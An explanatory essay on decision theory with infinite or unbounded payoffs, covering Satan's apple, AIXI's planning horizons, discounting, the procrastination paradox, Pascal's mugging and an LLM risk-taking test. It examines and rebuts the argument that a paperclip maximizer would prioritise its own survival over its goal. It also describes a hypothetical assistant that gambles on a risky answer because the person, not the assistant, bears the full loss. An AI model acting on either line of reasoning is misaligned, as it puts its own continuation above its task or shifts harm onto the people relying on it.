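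In a story from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), the choices come one per day rather than infinitely many in an hour. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. The man accepts, since Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant. At the end of that day, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he stays in Hell one more day first. The man accepts every such offer, so he spends eternity in Hell while the number of days he is owed in Heaven keeps growing.

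Arntzenius and colleagues present this as related to Pollock's wine, and they mention a more realistic case, Cliff Landesman's question of when to terminate a charitable trust. Their first diagnosis is that the man judges each offer as if it were the last, when its value depends on what he will do about later offers. For example, a day in Hell is worth accepting in return for two days in Heaven only if he eventually goes to Heaven.

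### McGee's bets against unbounded utility

Philosophers call a set of bets a Dutch book if an agent would accept each of them but is certain to lose by accepting them all. In 1999 Vann McGee described one for agents with unbounded utility. In the version Arntzenius and colleagues give, Ivan will toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and he offers Bill an endless list of bets on when that will happen. Bill's utility equals the number of dollars he has.

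| Bet | Bill loses | Bill wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $9 if on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if on toss 2 | $21 if on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if on toss 3 | $45 if on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

Every bet has a positive expected gain, so Bill accepts them all. But each possible loss is $1 more than the prize on the previous bet. If tails first comes on toss 2, for example, Bill wins $9 on bet 2 and loses $10 on bet 3. He ends up $1 poorer however the coin lands.

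If Bill accepts only the first n bets, he has a 1/2ⁿ chance of winning 3 × (2ⁿ − 1) dollars, and his total expected gain is 2 − 1/2ⁿ dollars. With 20 bets, he has about a one-in-a-million chance of winning $3.1 million and will almost certainly lose $1. Each extra bet makes the prize larger and less likely, as each extra year did with the wine. If he accepts all of them, he has no chance of winning.

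McGee concluded that a rational agent's utility must be bounded. A bound does block these bets, because Ivan's prizes have to keep growing. Yudkowsky replies that the total value of the first n bets approaches a positive number as n grows, while the value of the whole list is −1, so a rational agent can accept any finite number of bets and still refuse the whole list. A commenter on his post objects that this amounts to accepting Dutch books as rational. The commenter argues that with bounded utility, the expected value of all the bets together equals the sum of their separate expected values, so choosing by expected value always gives the right result.

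Arntzenius and colleagues also resist putting an upper limit on utility. They imagine that Methuselah would give up a sure dollar for any nonzero chance of extending his life, provided the extension is long enough. His utility is unbounded, but they find his preferences perfectly coherent. They also show that Ivan can make the same profit from people with bounded utility. He splits each bet into many small ones and offers each to a different person, who risks $1 to win more than $2. Each person has a good reason to accept, but together they are certain to lose $1.

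A ceiling therefore protects a single agent from McGee's bets, but it doesn't protect a group, and it didn't make the agent drink the riskless wine. The bets are at best a weak argument for a ceiling.

Another of their puzzles needs only two trades, not infinitely many bets, although the tickets traded have infinitely many possible prizes. Ticket A will pay a power of 2 in dollars ($1, $2, $4, $8 and so on), with probabilities that make its expected value infinite. Ticket B pays twice as much as A with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7, except that it pays $2 if A pays $1. If A pays $4, for instance, B is worth about $4.57 on average. B looks better whatever A pays, so an owner of A would pay a cent to swap. The probabilities also make A look better whatever B pays, so the owner would then pay another cent to swap back.

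### Satan's Apple

Another puzzle from the same paper doesn't involve unbounded utility. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, gives a version with numbers. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. The first piece is half the apple, the next a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, and finishes within two minutes. Each piece she eats gives her utility equal to its fraction of the apple. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from the Garden of Eden, which lowers her utility by 10 units.

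Satan argues that Eve should take the first piece whatever else she does. If she takes only finitely many others, the first piece gives her an extra half unit and she still stays in the Garden. If she takes infinitely many others, God will expel her anyway, so she may as well have the half unit. The same argument applies to every piece. If Eve follows it each time, she eats the whole apple and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9 units. She could have had 0 by refusing everything, or more than 0.999 by taking only the first ten pieces.

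Suppose first that Eve chooses all her pieces in a single decision. Arntzenius and colleagues compare this with choosing clothes for a party. If someone has finitely many possible outfits and her green pants improve every one, the best outfit must include the green pants. This reasoning requires a best outfit, but Eve has no best set of pieces, because she can always add one more to any finite set. So although piece 1 would improve any set that lacks it, she doesn't have to choose a set that contains it, and can just pick a large finite number of pieces.

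If Satan offers the pieces one at a time, what Eve should do depends on whether she can bind herself by committing now to a whole sequence of later choices. If she can, she can commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. If she can't, it depends on how she thinks one choice will affect the next. She should refuse the first piece if she believes that taking it would lead her to take all the rest and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all.

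In the hard case, Eve is sure that her present choice won't influence her later ones. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece. Planning to stop after a million wouldn't help, because she would still have a good reason to take piece 1,000,001 when it arrived. To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with an endless row of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on her behalf. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so the best he can do for Eve is to take piece 37.

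Even a strong ability to commit may not be enough. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with the point that a tiny, independent chance of lapsing at each piece would ruin Eve's plan. If she had one chance in 10 million of taking each later piece despite her resolution, she would be certain to take infinitely many of them, for the same reason that endless attempts at a one-in-a-million project are certain to produce a success eventually.

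### Whether being unable to commit is an excuse

Arntzenius and colleagues hold that Eve makes no irrational choice if she takes every piece. She suffers, they think, because she can't bind herself, which isn't a defect of rationality. They also reject the idea that her whole series of choices could be irrational when no single choice is. People face one decision at a time, they argue, so a rule about whole series would not motivate them.

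Meacham replies that the ability to bind oneself would put Eve in a different situation with different options. She may do well there, but the advice of standard decision theory is still terrible in the situation she is in. He accepts that we can't blame a theory for a bad result that every theory would share, but other theories can do better here. Under cohesive decision theory, which he constructs, an agent makes the choices that, given its initial beliefs and desires, it would have bound itself to make at the start. An agent can follow this rule without being able to bind itself.

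Because Eve has no best plan, Meacham's theory permits her to stop at some point but doesn't require it. Taking the next piece is always part of some good enough plan too, so she could take every piece without ever making a choice that the theory forbids. He notes that theories by Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen go further, and require an agent to stop if it has planned to. His own theory also has questionable implications elsewhere. It implies that an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar should go there and not drink, even if she expects to give in once she arrives.

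Excusing Eve because she cannot bind herself may also excuse too much. Someone with circular preferences could likewise escape a money pump by binding herself to refuse the last trade, so it is unclear why being unable to do so wouldn't excuse her too. Arntzenius and colleagues can answer that the circular trader's judgments conflict with one another, and that losing money only reveals the conflict. Eve's judgments don't conflict, because infinitely many good deals can add up to a bad one.

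Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, draw a more general lesson. They call the pattern discontinuity at infinity, meaning that a series of choices gets better and better, but the choice it approaches is much worse than the series would suggest. Agents in such cases are vulnerable to a money pump even though their preferences have no obvious defect. They examine several solutions, including binding and models of how an agent's expectations about its own choices change as it deliberates, and conclude that if these solutions fail, money-pump arguments are invalid.

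This would weaken one of the main tests for inconsistent preferences. A defender could limit the test to finite series of trades with finitely many prizes, where there is always a best combination to compare with what the agent did. The circular trader would still fail, but an agent would no longer fail merely for giving unlimited weight to tiny probabilities, since the money pumps against such agents rely on infinitely many prizes or bets.

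The agent that never drinks its wine is still open to the simpler criticism that it followed the worst policy available by its own standards, even though each postponement was an improvement. Someone who takes a long shot and loses can say that the gamble was worth more to her than the safe plan. An agent that waits forever with the riskless wine can't say this, because it ranks never drinking below every alternative it had.

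### Stopping when it is good enough

An agent that bound itself to a plan would drink the wine, but it would still have to choose a date. One way to choose is satisficing, an idea Pollock credits to Herbert Simon, who proposed it in 1955. The agent sets a threshold and accepts a plan that reaches it, even if better plans exist. Pollock rejects this because a satisficing agent stays content with its plan after finding a better one. With EverBetter Wine, that is an advantage, since an agent that switched to every better plan would never drink.

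Meacham adopts a rule of this kind for cases with no best option. If the expected utilities of the available plans approach a limit, the agent may choose any plan very close to it. If there is no limit, the agent may choose any plan whose expected utility exceeds some very large number. For the agent that was unsure of its hazard rate, the limit was 100 units. Drinking in about year 480 gives it an expected 99 units, so it can choose that date knowing that no other would be more than 1 unit better.

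Without a limit, any threshold seems arbitrary. An agent that requires a million units has no good reason not to require a billion. Arntzenius and colleagues therefore give up on saying which choice is rational and only rank the choices. If God offers someone any finite lifespan, asking for two years is better than asking for one, three is better than two, and so on. *The Number Choosing Game* similarly describes a player who can have any finite number of units just by naming it. It concludes that nobody could play the game with perfect rationality, because naming a vastly larger number would always have taken no more effort. A commenter replies that the right response is to mark the problem as unsolvable and move on, but a reply points out that the player would still have to pick a number.

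The objection is correct that no threshold is special. But a rule against choosing a plan whenever a better one exists would forbid every plan, and an agent that followed it would get nothing. Arntzenius and colleagues compare the choice to that of Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally attractive bales of hay and will pick one rather than starve. The comparison is imperfect because the agent, unlike the ass, always gives up something better. Still, it does so whichever date it picks, so giving up something better can't make any particular date a mistake.

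Whether satisficing keeps an agent away from long shots depends on what the agent counts as enough. Suppose the agent has the wine that gains 3 percent a year with a known hazard of 1 percent. If it decides to drink once the wine itself is worth 1,000 units, it will wait until year 234 and has about a 10 percent chance of getting there. If it instead looks for a plan with an expected value of a billion units, it must wait until year 1,063 and has about one chance in 44,000 of drinking the wine.

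## From 2000: artificial agents with no deadline

The designer of an artificial agent has to specify how far ahead it should look, a decision nobody had to make for the imaginary agents that never drank their wine. The artificial agent will then follow the designer's instruction, whatever the consequences.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter met this problem when he described AIXI, an idealised agent, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward, which has an upper limit. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, so no real computer could run it. Like Levin's search, it halves the weight of a hypothesis for each extra bit needed to describe it. (Later writers on Pascal's mugging found that this weighting causes a separate problem when rewards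 have no upper limit.) AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward up to its horizon. Hutter considered the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the model.

### Fixed, infinite and moving horizons

If the designer knows how long the agent will run, the horizon can be the agent's last cycle. Usually the designer doesn't know, because people keep an agent running longer if it performs well.

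Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* uses an example to show how a longer lifetime changes an agent's best plan. An agent that works for s consecutive days earns s² days of holiday, and only holidays bring any reward. If it will last 110 days, it should work for 10 and rest for 100. If it will last 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. Splitting the work into shorter stretches would be worse, since repeatedly working for two days and resting for four makes only two thirds of the days holidays.

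Hutter also defines a version of AIXI with no last cycle, which takes an action that is best for arbitrarily long lifetimes. For any long enough lifetime, the best thing to do today is work. This agent therefore works every day and never receives a reward. (Hutter's heading for the passage is "Immortal agents are lazy", although this one never takes a day off.)

A very large finite horizon isn't much better. Hutter wasn't sure whether the exact choice would matter much if the horizon were large and simple to describe, such as 2 to the power of 2¹⁶ cycles. With that horizon, the number of days before the agent's first holiday would have nearly 10,000 digits. The agent would also have to predict far ahead. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter warns that he can show its predictions to be accurate only when its experience is much longer than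 the period it is predicting.

Many game-playing programs instead use a moving horizon, looking a fixed number of moves ahead at every turn. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, describe a prize that is worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. The agent can take it only once, and counts only rewards at the present step and the next. It prefers 2/3 at the next step to 1/2 now, so it waits. It then prefers 3/4 to 2/3 and waits again. The same happens at every step, so it never takes the prize. Lattimore and Hutter add that game-playing programs rarely seem to have this problem in practice, presumably because few games reward delay like this.

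The horizon can also move away faster as the agent ages. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter warns that an agent that plans up to cycle k² when it is in cycle k can do very badly. In the holiday example, an agent that has worked for nine days plans on day 10 up to day 100. If it stopped working now, it would have 81 days of holiday and could earn a few more later. If it works for one more day, it can rest for all of the remaining 90. On day 11 it plans up to day 121, and one more day of work is again the best choice, so it keeps postponing its holiday to the next day.

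A constant discount factor avoids these failures. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent with a factor of 0.9 per step plans to take the prize at the third step, and keeps to that plan when it gets there. But the designer has to choose the factor. At 0.999, the agent waits until step 31, and at 0.999999, until about step 1,000. As the factor approaches 1, the wait grows without limit.

### A horizon that grows with age

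A constant discount factor has no last date, yet it still limits how far ahead the agent effectively looks. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, defines the effective horizon as the number of steps after which at most half of the remaining weight is left. If Γₖ is the sum of the weights of all steps from k onwards, it is the smallest h for which

Γₖ₊ₕ ≤ ½ Γₖ

One half is a convention, and *AIXIjs* (2017) uses a version that covers any share of the available reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, half of the total discount weight lies within the first 69 steps and 99 percent within about 460.

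For any constant effective horizon, some task needs a longer one. Hutter points out that looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. He solves this by making the weight of a step depend on its date instead of on how far away it is.

| Weight of step t | Effective horizon at step 10 | At step 100 | At step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 up to step 1,000, then 0 | 496 | 451 | 1 |
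| 0.99ᵗ | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| 1 / (t(t + 1)) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 / (t × (log t)²) | about 100 | about 10,000 | about 1 million |

In the third row, the agent looks as far ahead as it has already lived. Hutter finds this appealing because the designer doesn't have to choose a time scale, and because people of age k rarely seem to plan for more than the next k years.

An agent whose patience changes might abandon its own plans. Lattimore and Hutter call an agent's discounting time consistent if the plan it ranks highest at one age is still the one it ranks highest later, whatever environment it is in. They let the agent use a different set of weights at every age. If w(k, t) is the weight that an agent of age k gives to date t, its discounting is time consistent exactly when, for every age k, there is some positive number a for which

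w(k, t) = a × w(1, t) for all dates t from k onwards

As the agent ages, it may scale all the remaining weights by the same factor, but it can't change their proportions. The weights in the third row meet this condition. One step of delay multiplies the weight by 0.83 at step 10 and by 0.98 at step 100, but the ratio of the weights on dates 100 and 101 stays the same as the agent ages.

If a payoff's weight depends only on the length of the delay, a constant discount factor is the only time-consistent choice, as the economist Robert Strotz found in 1955. Lattimore and Hutter report that many people break this rule by preferring $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but $20 now to $50 in three weeks. Dividing a payoff by 1 plus the number of weeks until it arrives, a form of hyperbolic discounting, gives the same pattern. The $20 now counts as 20 and the $50 in three weeks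 as 12.5, but three years earlier the $50 counted for more. In the simulations described in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), hyperbolic discounting made an agent procrastinate. An agent that knows its preferences will shift can plan around the change, as a recovering alcoholic does by pouring away the drink in the morning.

Uncertainty about a hazard rate doesn't cause this problem, even though it makes the agent more patient as it survives. Once the agent has reached year 100, its chance of reaching year 200 is its original chance of reaching year 200 divided by its original chance of reaching year 100. The original chance of reaching any other later date is divided by the same number, as the condition requires.

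### Why older agents explore more

An agent with a constant discount factor can settle permanently on a mediocre option because it gives too little weight to the later benefits of finding a better one. Suppose the agent must give up 20 units to run a test that has a 10 percent chance of showing it how to earn 1 extra unit at every later step. With a factor of 0.99, those extra units are worth 99 in total, so the test is worth only 9.9 and the agent never runs it. With the weights in the third row, an extra unit at every later step is worth k present units to an agent at step k, so the test is worth running once the agent is past step 200.

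Statisticians measure such losses as regret, the total payoff an agent misses by not always choosing the best option. Lattimore and Hutter note that the regret of an agent learning about slot machines can grow in proportion to time if the agent uses constant discounting, but under certain conditions grows more slowly if the agent is more farsighted.

More exploration helps only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. In another of Hutter's examples, the agent's first action sends it to heaven or hell forever. It can't find out in advance which action leads where, so even an unlimited horizon doesn't help it choose.

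A growing horizon also makes an agent more willing to take long shots. In the original example, suppose the long shot pays 1 unit a year forever if it succeeds. At age k, the agent prefers a one-in-a-million chance of that payoff to the safe plan's 100 years if 0.000001 is greater than 100 / (k + 100). It therefore chooses the safe plan until it is about 100 million years old, and the long shot after that. The agent is still consistent, because from the beginning it would have endorsed switching at that age.

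### Average reward and the endless go player

An agent can also compare endless streams of reward by the rate at which they yield reward. Suppose an agent plays go forever, gaining 1 unit for each win and losing 1 for each defeat. If it plays slowly, a game takes an hour and it wins 70 percent of the time. If it plays fast, a game takes 20 minutes and it wins 60 percent of the time.

- slow play: 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 units an hour
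- fast play: 3 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6 units an hour

Both totals are infinite, but fast play yields 50% more reward per hour. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) lists this measure, the average reward per step or "gain", as a standard alternative to discounting.

A finite delay does not change an average taken over infinite time. If the agent waits a million years before its first game, its long-run average is still 0.6. A finite loss doesn't change the average either. Suppose a professional offers lessons, each of which takes a week, costs 50 units, and turns 1 percent of the agent's remaining losses into wins. If the agent plays fast and never sleeps, the first lesson sets it back about 151 units, including the games it misses, and it recoups this in just under nine months. Each further lesson takes longer to recoup but always raises the average. An agent that cares only about the average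 will therefore always want another lesson before it plays, and if it keeps taking them it will never play again.

Some reward streams have no long-run average. If an agent receives a reward of 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for four, 0 for eight and so on, its average keeps moving between about one third and two thirds. Hutter proves that if the long-run average and the long-run discounted value both converge, they are equal.

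The statistician David Blackwell proposed a stricter test in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every discount factor close enough to 1. Starting to play at once passes this test and waiting a million years doesn't, since any discounting makes the delay a loss. If the agent can be in only finitely many situations and has finitely many actions, a Blackwell-optimal policy always exists. This guarantee doesn't cover the lessons example, because the agent could have taken any number of lessons. The more patient it is, the more lessons it should take, so no number is best for every factor near 1.

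If an improbable plan would yield 1 unit a year forever on success, and a safe plan yields 100 units in total, both criteria rank the improbable plan higher, however small its chance of success. On the long-run average, this is because the safe plan's 100 units average to zero over unlimited time. The criteria differ if success would yield 1 unit a year for only a billion years. Both plans then average zero, so an agent using the average is indifferent between them, whereas Blackwell's test ranks them by expected total.

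### Leaving it to a later self

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky described a case, now known as the procrastination paradox, in which an agent delays forever although it gains nothing by waiting. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares discussed it in their work on agents that rewrite themselves or build successors.

The agent's goal is that someone presses a button at least once, and it doesn't matter when. Each day it can press the button or leave the job to the next day's version of itself. It is willing to do anything that it can prove will achieve the goal. It reasons as follows:

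- Tomorrow's version will have the same goal, and will act only after proving that its action achieves it.
- Whatever tomorrow's version proves is true, because it reasons as reliably as I do.
- The goal will therefore be achieved even if I do nothing today.

Every later version can reason in the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. The error is in the second step. Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb showed that a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. A designer who simply builds in the assumption that whatever the system proves is true makes the paradox possible. One remedy is for each version to trust only successors that use weaker axioms. The designer can set up the chain of successors so that it has to end, and the last version can't leave the button to anyone else. But this also limits how many successors the agent can have.

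An agent that cared even slightly about pressing the button sooner would have a reason to press it today. The mistake of an agent without that preference is a false belief about what its later selves will do. This makes the agent easier to criticise than Eve, who could predict her later choices correctly and still take every piece of the apple.

Casper (2020) argues in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* that even a very capable agent may not notice such a mistake, since a system can be highly successful in general and still have a stable flaw that shows only in rare situations. The moving horizon in game programs is a flaw of this kind, as it does little harm until a game rewards endless delay.

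### Would an immortal maximizer ever make anything?

People have long argued online about an agent that wants to fill the world with some product, usually paperclips. In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky defines the agent's utility as the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe.

Some participants claim that such an agent would never make a paperclip. Comets, hostile aliens and dangers nobody has thought of could destroy it, and any energy it spent on paperclips would leave less for protecting itself. Since everything else depends on its survival, they argue, protection should always come first.

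The reply is that an agent that only ever protects itself makes no paperclips and gets a utility of zero. Making one paperclip and then only surviving would be better. Survival matters to this agent only because it allows more paperclips to exist.

The reply shows that protecting itself forever is a bad policy, but not when the agent should start production. That depends on how much safety the agent can buy. Suppose it spends a constant share y of its resources on production and the rest on protection, and that its yearly hazard rate is a + 0.01 × y². Here a is the part of the hazard that no protection can remove. The agent lasts about 1 / (a + 0.01y²) years on average, so if full production would yield 1 unit a year, its expected output is about

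y / (a + 0.01y²)

| Hazard that no protection can remove | Best share for production | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 10% | 500 |
| 1 in a million a year | 1% | 5,000 |
| 1 in 100 million a year | 0.1% | 50,000 |
| none | no best share | no limit |

Full production would yield only about 100 units in each case, so putting most resources into protection can be sensible. But as long as some hazard remains whatever the agent does, the best share for production is above zero. Without that remaining hazard, the agent is like the undiscounted savers, for whom a smaller share was always better unless it was zero. The claim that the agent would never produce anything therefore requires the benefits of protection to grow without limit, and even then producing nothing would be the worst policy available.

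Whether the agent should start early also depends on its exact goal. If it values each second that a paperclip lasts, starting early adds value, especially if paperclips can outlast the agent. If it values only the number ever made, the only drawback of delay is the risk that the agent will come to an end first. Even a limited goal may not make the agent stop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly one million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has counted correctly or that its memories are real, so it may keep checking forever.

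Other participants ask whether the agent would devote itself to outliving the universe. One argument is that immortality would be infinitely valuable, so any real chance of it should override every other aim. This works only if utility keeps adding up without limit and infinite payoffs override finite ones. If extra millennia add less and less value, their total may be finite. Under a literal reading of Yudkowsky's definition, paperclips that exist after the universe has ended don't count.

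The argument also needs a positive probability of success. Critics object that work uses up a limited supply of usable energy, and that even an isolated machine in deep space would lose heat as radiation. Defenders suggest reversible computers, which might need very little energy, or an escape to another universe. Both ideas are speculative, but an agent that gives infinite value to success doesn't need them to be likely. Whether it should give up everything else to pursue them is the same question of fanaticism, now applied to the end of the universe rather than the end of the agent.

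### Survival and risk in a model and a small test

Artificial agents can also fail by running out of resources. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents whose budget rises and falls with their rewards. An agent has to stop when its budget reaches zero, but it isn't liable for any losses beyond that budget.

One of their examples is an assistant that wants to keep a person satisfied. Its budget is the person's goodwill, and it can respond to a question in three ways:

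| Response | Possible results | Expected reward | With 10 units of goodwill and one round left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

In the last column, the assistant can't lose more than its 10 units, so the very detailed answer looks best. The person who relies on it may still lose the full 100. A larger penalty wouldn't change the choice, because the assistant would still lose only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer has to make a safer response more rewarding instead.

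They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent with a small budget takes risks when few rounds remain and plays safe when many do. With a large enough budget, it maximizes expected reward. Here a longer horizon makes the agent more cautious, whereas in the original example it made the long shot more attractive. An agent that goes broke early misses every later round, so it loses more when the horizon is longer. In the original example, failure means losing 100 units however far ahead the agent looks, because the safe plan ends after a century. If the safe plan also paid 1 unit a year forever, a one-in-a-million chance of the same income would not be worth taking at any horizon.

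Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave a simple game to five language models. The player starts with $1. In each round, a silver coin pays $1 for certain, and a gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. A player who runs out of money has to stop. Over n rounds, taking gold first and silver after that gives an expected final wealth of (10 + n) / 2 dollars, while taking only silver gives 1 + n, so one gamble is better in a game of fewer than eight rounds.

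With ten rounds to play, all five models chose silver first. With three rounds, the three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold when told to take as much time as they needed and silver when told to answer quickly. The other two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose silver in the three-round game.

These choices fit the theory, but Jarne Ornia and colleagues present them as qualitative observations, not statistical evidence. Some of the models' explanations are less convincing than their choices. In the three-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly works out that a player with $1 can lose only $1. In the ten-round game, it counts the full $10 loss and reaches the right answer by a faulty calculation.

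The prompt also included an instruction to maximize expected returns, so the test measured how well the models could find the best move for a given goal, not how much risk they would choose to take. The gamble had an even chance of success, so the results don't show what these models would do with a one-in-a-million chance.

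## From 2007: Pascal's mugging and ignoring tiny probabilities

So far, the odds of each long shot have been known. A real agent has to estimate them, and it can rarely be certain that an extraordinary promise is false. If it lets a large enough payoff outweigh any probability, however tiny, anyone who makes it a big enough promise can control what it does.

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 simulated people if he doesn't get it. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷ or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with about 7.6 trillion threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

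The name refers to the 17th-century philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of an infinitely good afterlife is reason enough to believe in God. A common reply is that other possible gods might reward disbelief, so the infinite payoffs cancel out. The payoffs in Pascal's mugging are finite, and they cancel only if their probabilities match exactly. The stranger's words are at least weak evidence for his claim, and the agent has to multiply any difference they make to the probabilities by 3↑↑↑↑3.

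*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) uses smaller numbers and makes Pascal the victim. Pascal has 10 livres in his wallet, which are worth one happy day to him. He values every happy day equally, with no ceiling and no discounting. An unarmed mugger claims to have magical powers, and Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) chance that the mugger has them and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days in exchange for the wallet. Pascal's expected gain is 10¹⁸ / 10¹⁶ − 1 = 99 happy days, so he hands it over.

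His arithmetic is correct. But he was more careful earlier in the conversation, when he thought the mugger much less likely to pay him 20,000 livres than 100. Once they turn to magic, he gives a single probability for every possible promise, so the mugger only has to name a large enough number.

### Why simplicity doesn't protect the agent

Pascal could instead work out a separate probability for each promise. One formal method is AIXI's, which halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit, so a 332-bit hypothesis gets a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

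In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) says that Bostrom's promise is too small to cause trouble for this method, because he would readily put the probability that a stranger has such powers below 1 in 10¹⁸. A promise to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives might also be too small, since a full description of the mugger's universe, powers and motives could easily take more than 332 bits. But if the mugger promises to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of a googol), the description needs only a few more symbols, so the probability falls only slightly while the payoff becomes vastly larger. To keep the expected gain small, the description would have to be more than a googol bits long.

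Yudkowsky also considered giving less weight to hypotheses that would need a lot of computing power. But this would mean assigning a higher probability to the galaxies being tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computing than real galaxies.

Peter de Blanc, who had discussed the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved that it is general. His theorem, in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), concerns an agent that considers every computable hypothesis consistent with its observations. It makes two assumptions:

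- The agent gives every such hypothesis a positive probability, and there is a computable rule that finds a positive lower limit for this probability from the hypothesis's description.
- The agent's utility function is computable and unbounded.

If a computable utility function is unbounded, the expected utility of trying anything new is a sum that never converges. Bounding the function ensures that the sum always converges, so expected utilities are well defined.

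The proof uses a function B(n), the largest output that any of the first n computer programs produces on a given input. B(n) exceeds every computable function infinitely often. If some computable function eventually stayed above it, then for some n, one of the first n programs could use that function to produce an output larger than B(n), which contradicts the definition of B. For each value of B(n), there is a hypothesis under which the agent's utility is at least that large in absolute value. The probabilities of these hypotheses shrink no faster than some computable rate. So infinitely often, the absolute value of the utility is larger than 1 divided by the probability, and the product of the two is at least 1. A sum with infinitely many terms of that size can't converge.

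In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), de Blanc extended the result to agents that act repeatedly, as AIXI does. If utility has no upper limit, every policy has an expected utility that is either infinite or undefined, and more observations don't help. He lists several ways out besides bounding utility. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, or care about something other than its own perceptions, or have a utility function that no program can compute. (AIXI itself escapes because its rewards have an upper limit.)

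This is worse than losing five dollars. An agent that pays the mugger at least prefers paying to refusing, but de Blanc's agent can't use expected utility to compare the two. The problem arises even if nobody threatens the agent, because every action it could take is a gamble similar to the St. Petersburg game.

### Making large promises less credible

The obvious remedy is to assign lower probabilities to larger promises. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's story with a Pascal who does this. He assigns a probability of 1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)) to the mugger delivering x days of bliss, so the expected value of any single promise is less than a millionth of a day of bliss.

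The mugger then introduces his boss. If he promises x days, she will have 2ˣ other people silently promise the same. Pascal doesn't know how many days the mugger will name, and when he adds up the possibilities, the total again has no limit. He gives the story about the boss one chance in 1,000 quadrillion of being true, but a fixed fraction of an unlimited total is still unlimited. Pascal can avoid this result by making his probabilities fall exponentially, but his only reason to do so is to keep his wallet.

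Hiller and Hasan's own solution is that Pascal may ignore the mugger's offer if there are many equally good rewards he might receive for refusing. This works only if the possibilities are symmetrical. As Yudkowsky points out, an agent that calculates the probabilities can't assume they will be exactly equal.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a principled reason for scepticism. If one person's choice decides the fate of N people, very few of those people can be in the chooser's position. Before looking at any evidence, an agent should therefore assign a probability of only about 1 in N to being in that position. N cancels out of the calculation, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. De Blanc's theorem also does not apply to Hanson's penalty, because no computable rule can find a lower limit for these probabilities from the hypotheses' descriptions.

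*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives another reason to make the penalty proportional to the payoff. If the probability fell faster than the payoff rose, a mugger who asked for a penny 2,000 times could succeed where one who asked for $20 at once would fail.

But the penalty can make an agent almost impossible to persuade. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers, and the agent still refuses, because a claim about a googolplex lives would take more than a googol bits of evidence to establish. For the same reason, the agent would have to reject a well-confirmed theory of physics if it implied that we could have a googolplex descendants.

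The problem is much milder for numbers that fit into the visible universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could hold 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that its fate depends on the 100 billion people who have lived so far. The penalty for being one of those people is about 10⁻⁶⁸, which takes only 226 bits of evidence to overcome. He eventually accepts this penalty, along with the complexity penalty, because he knows of no better candidate.

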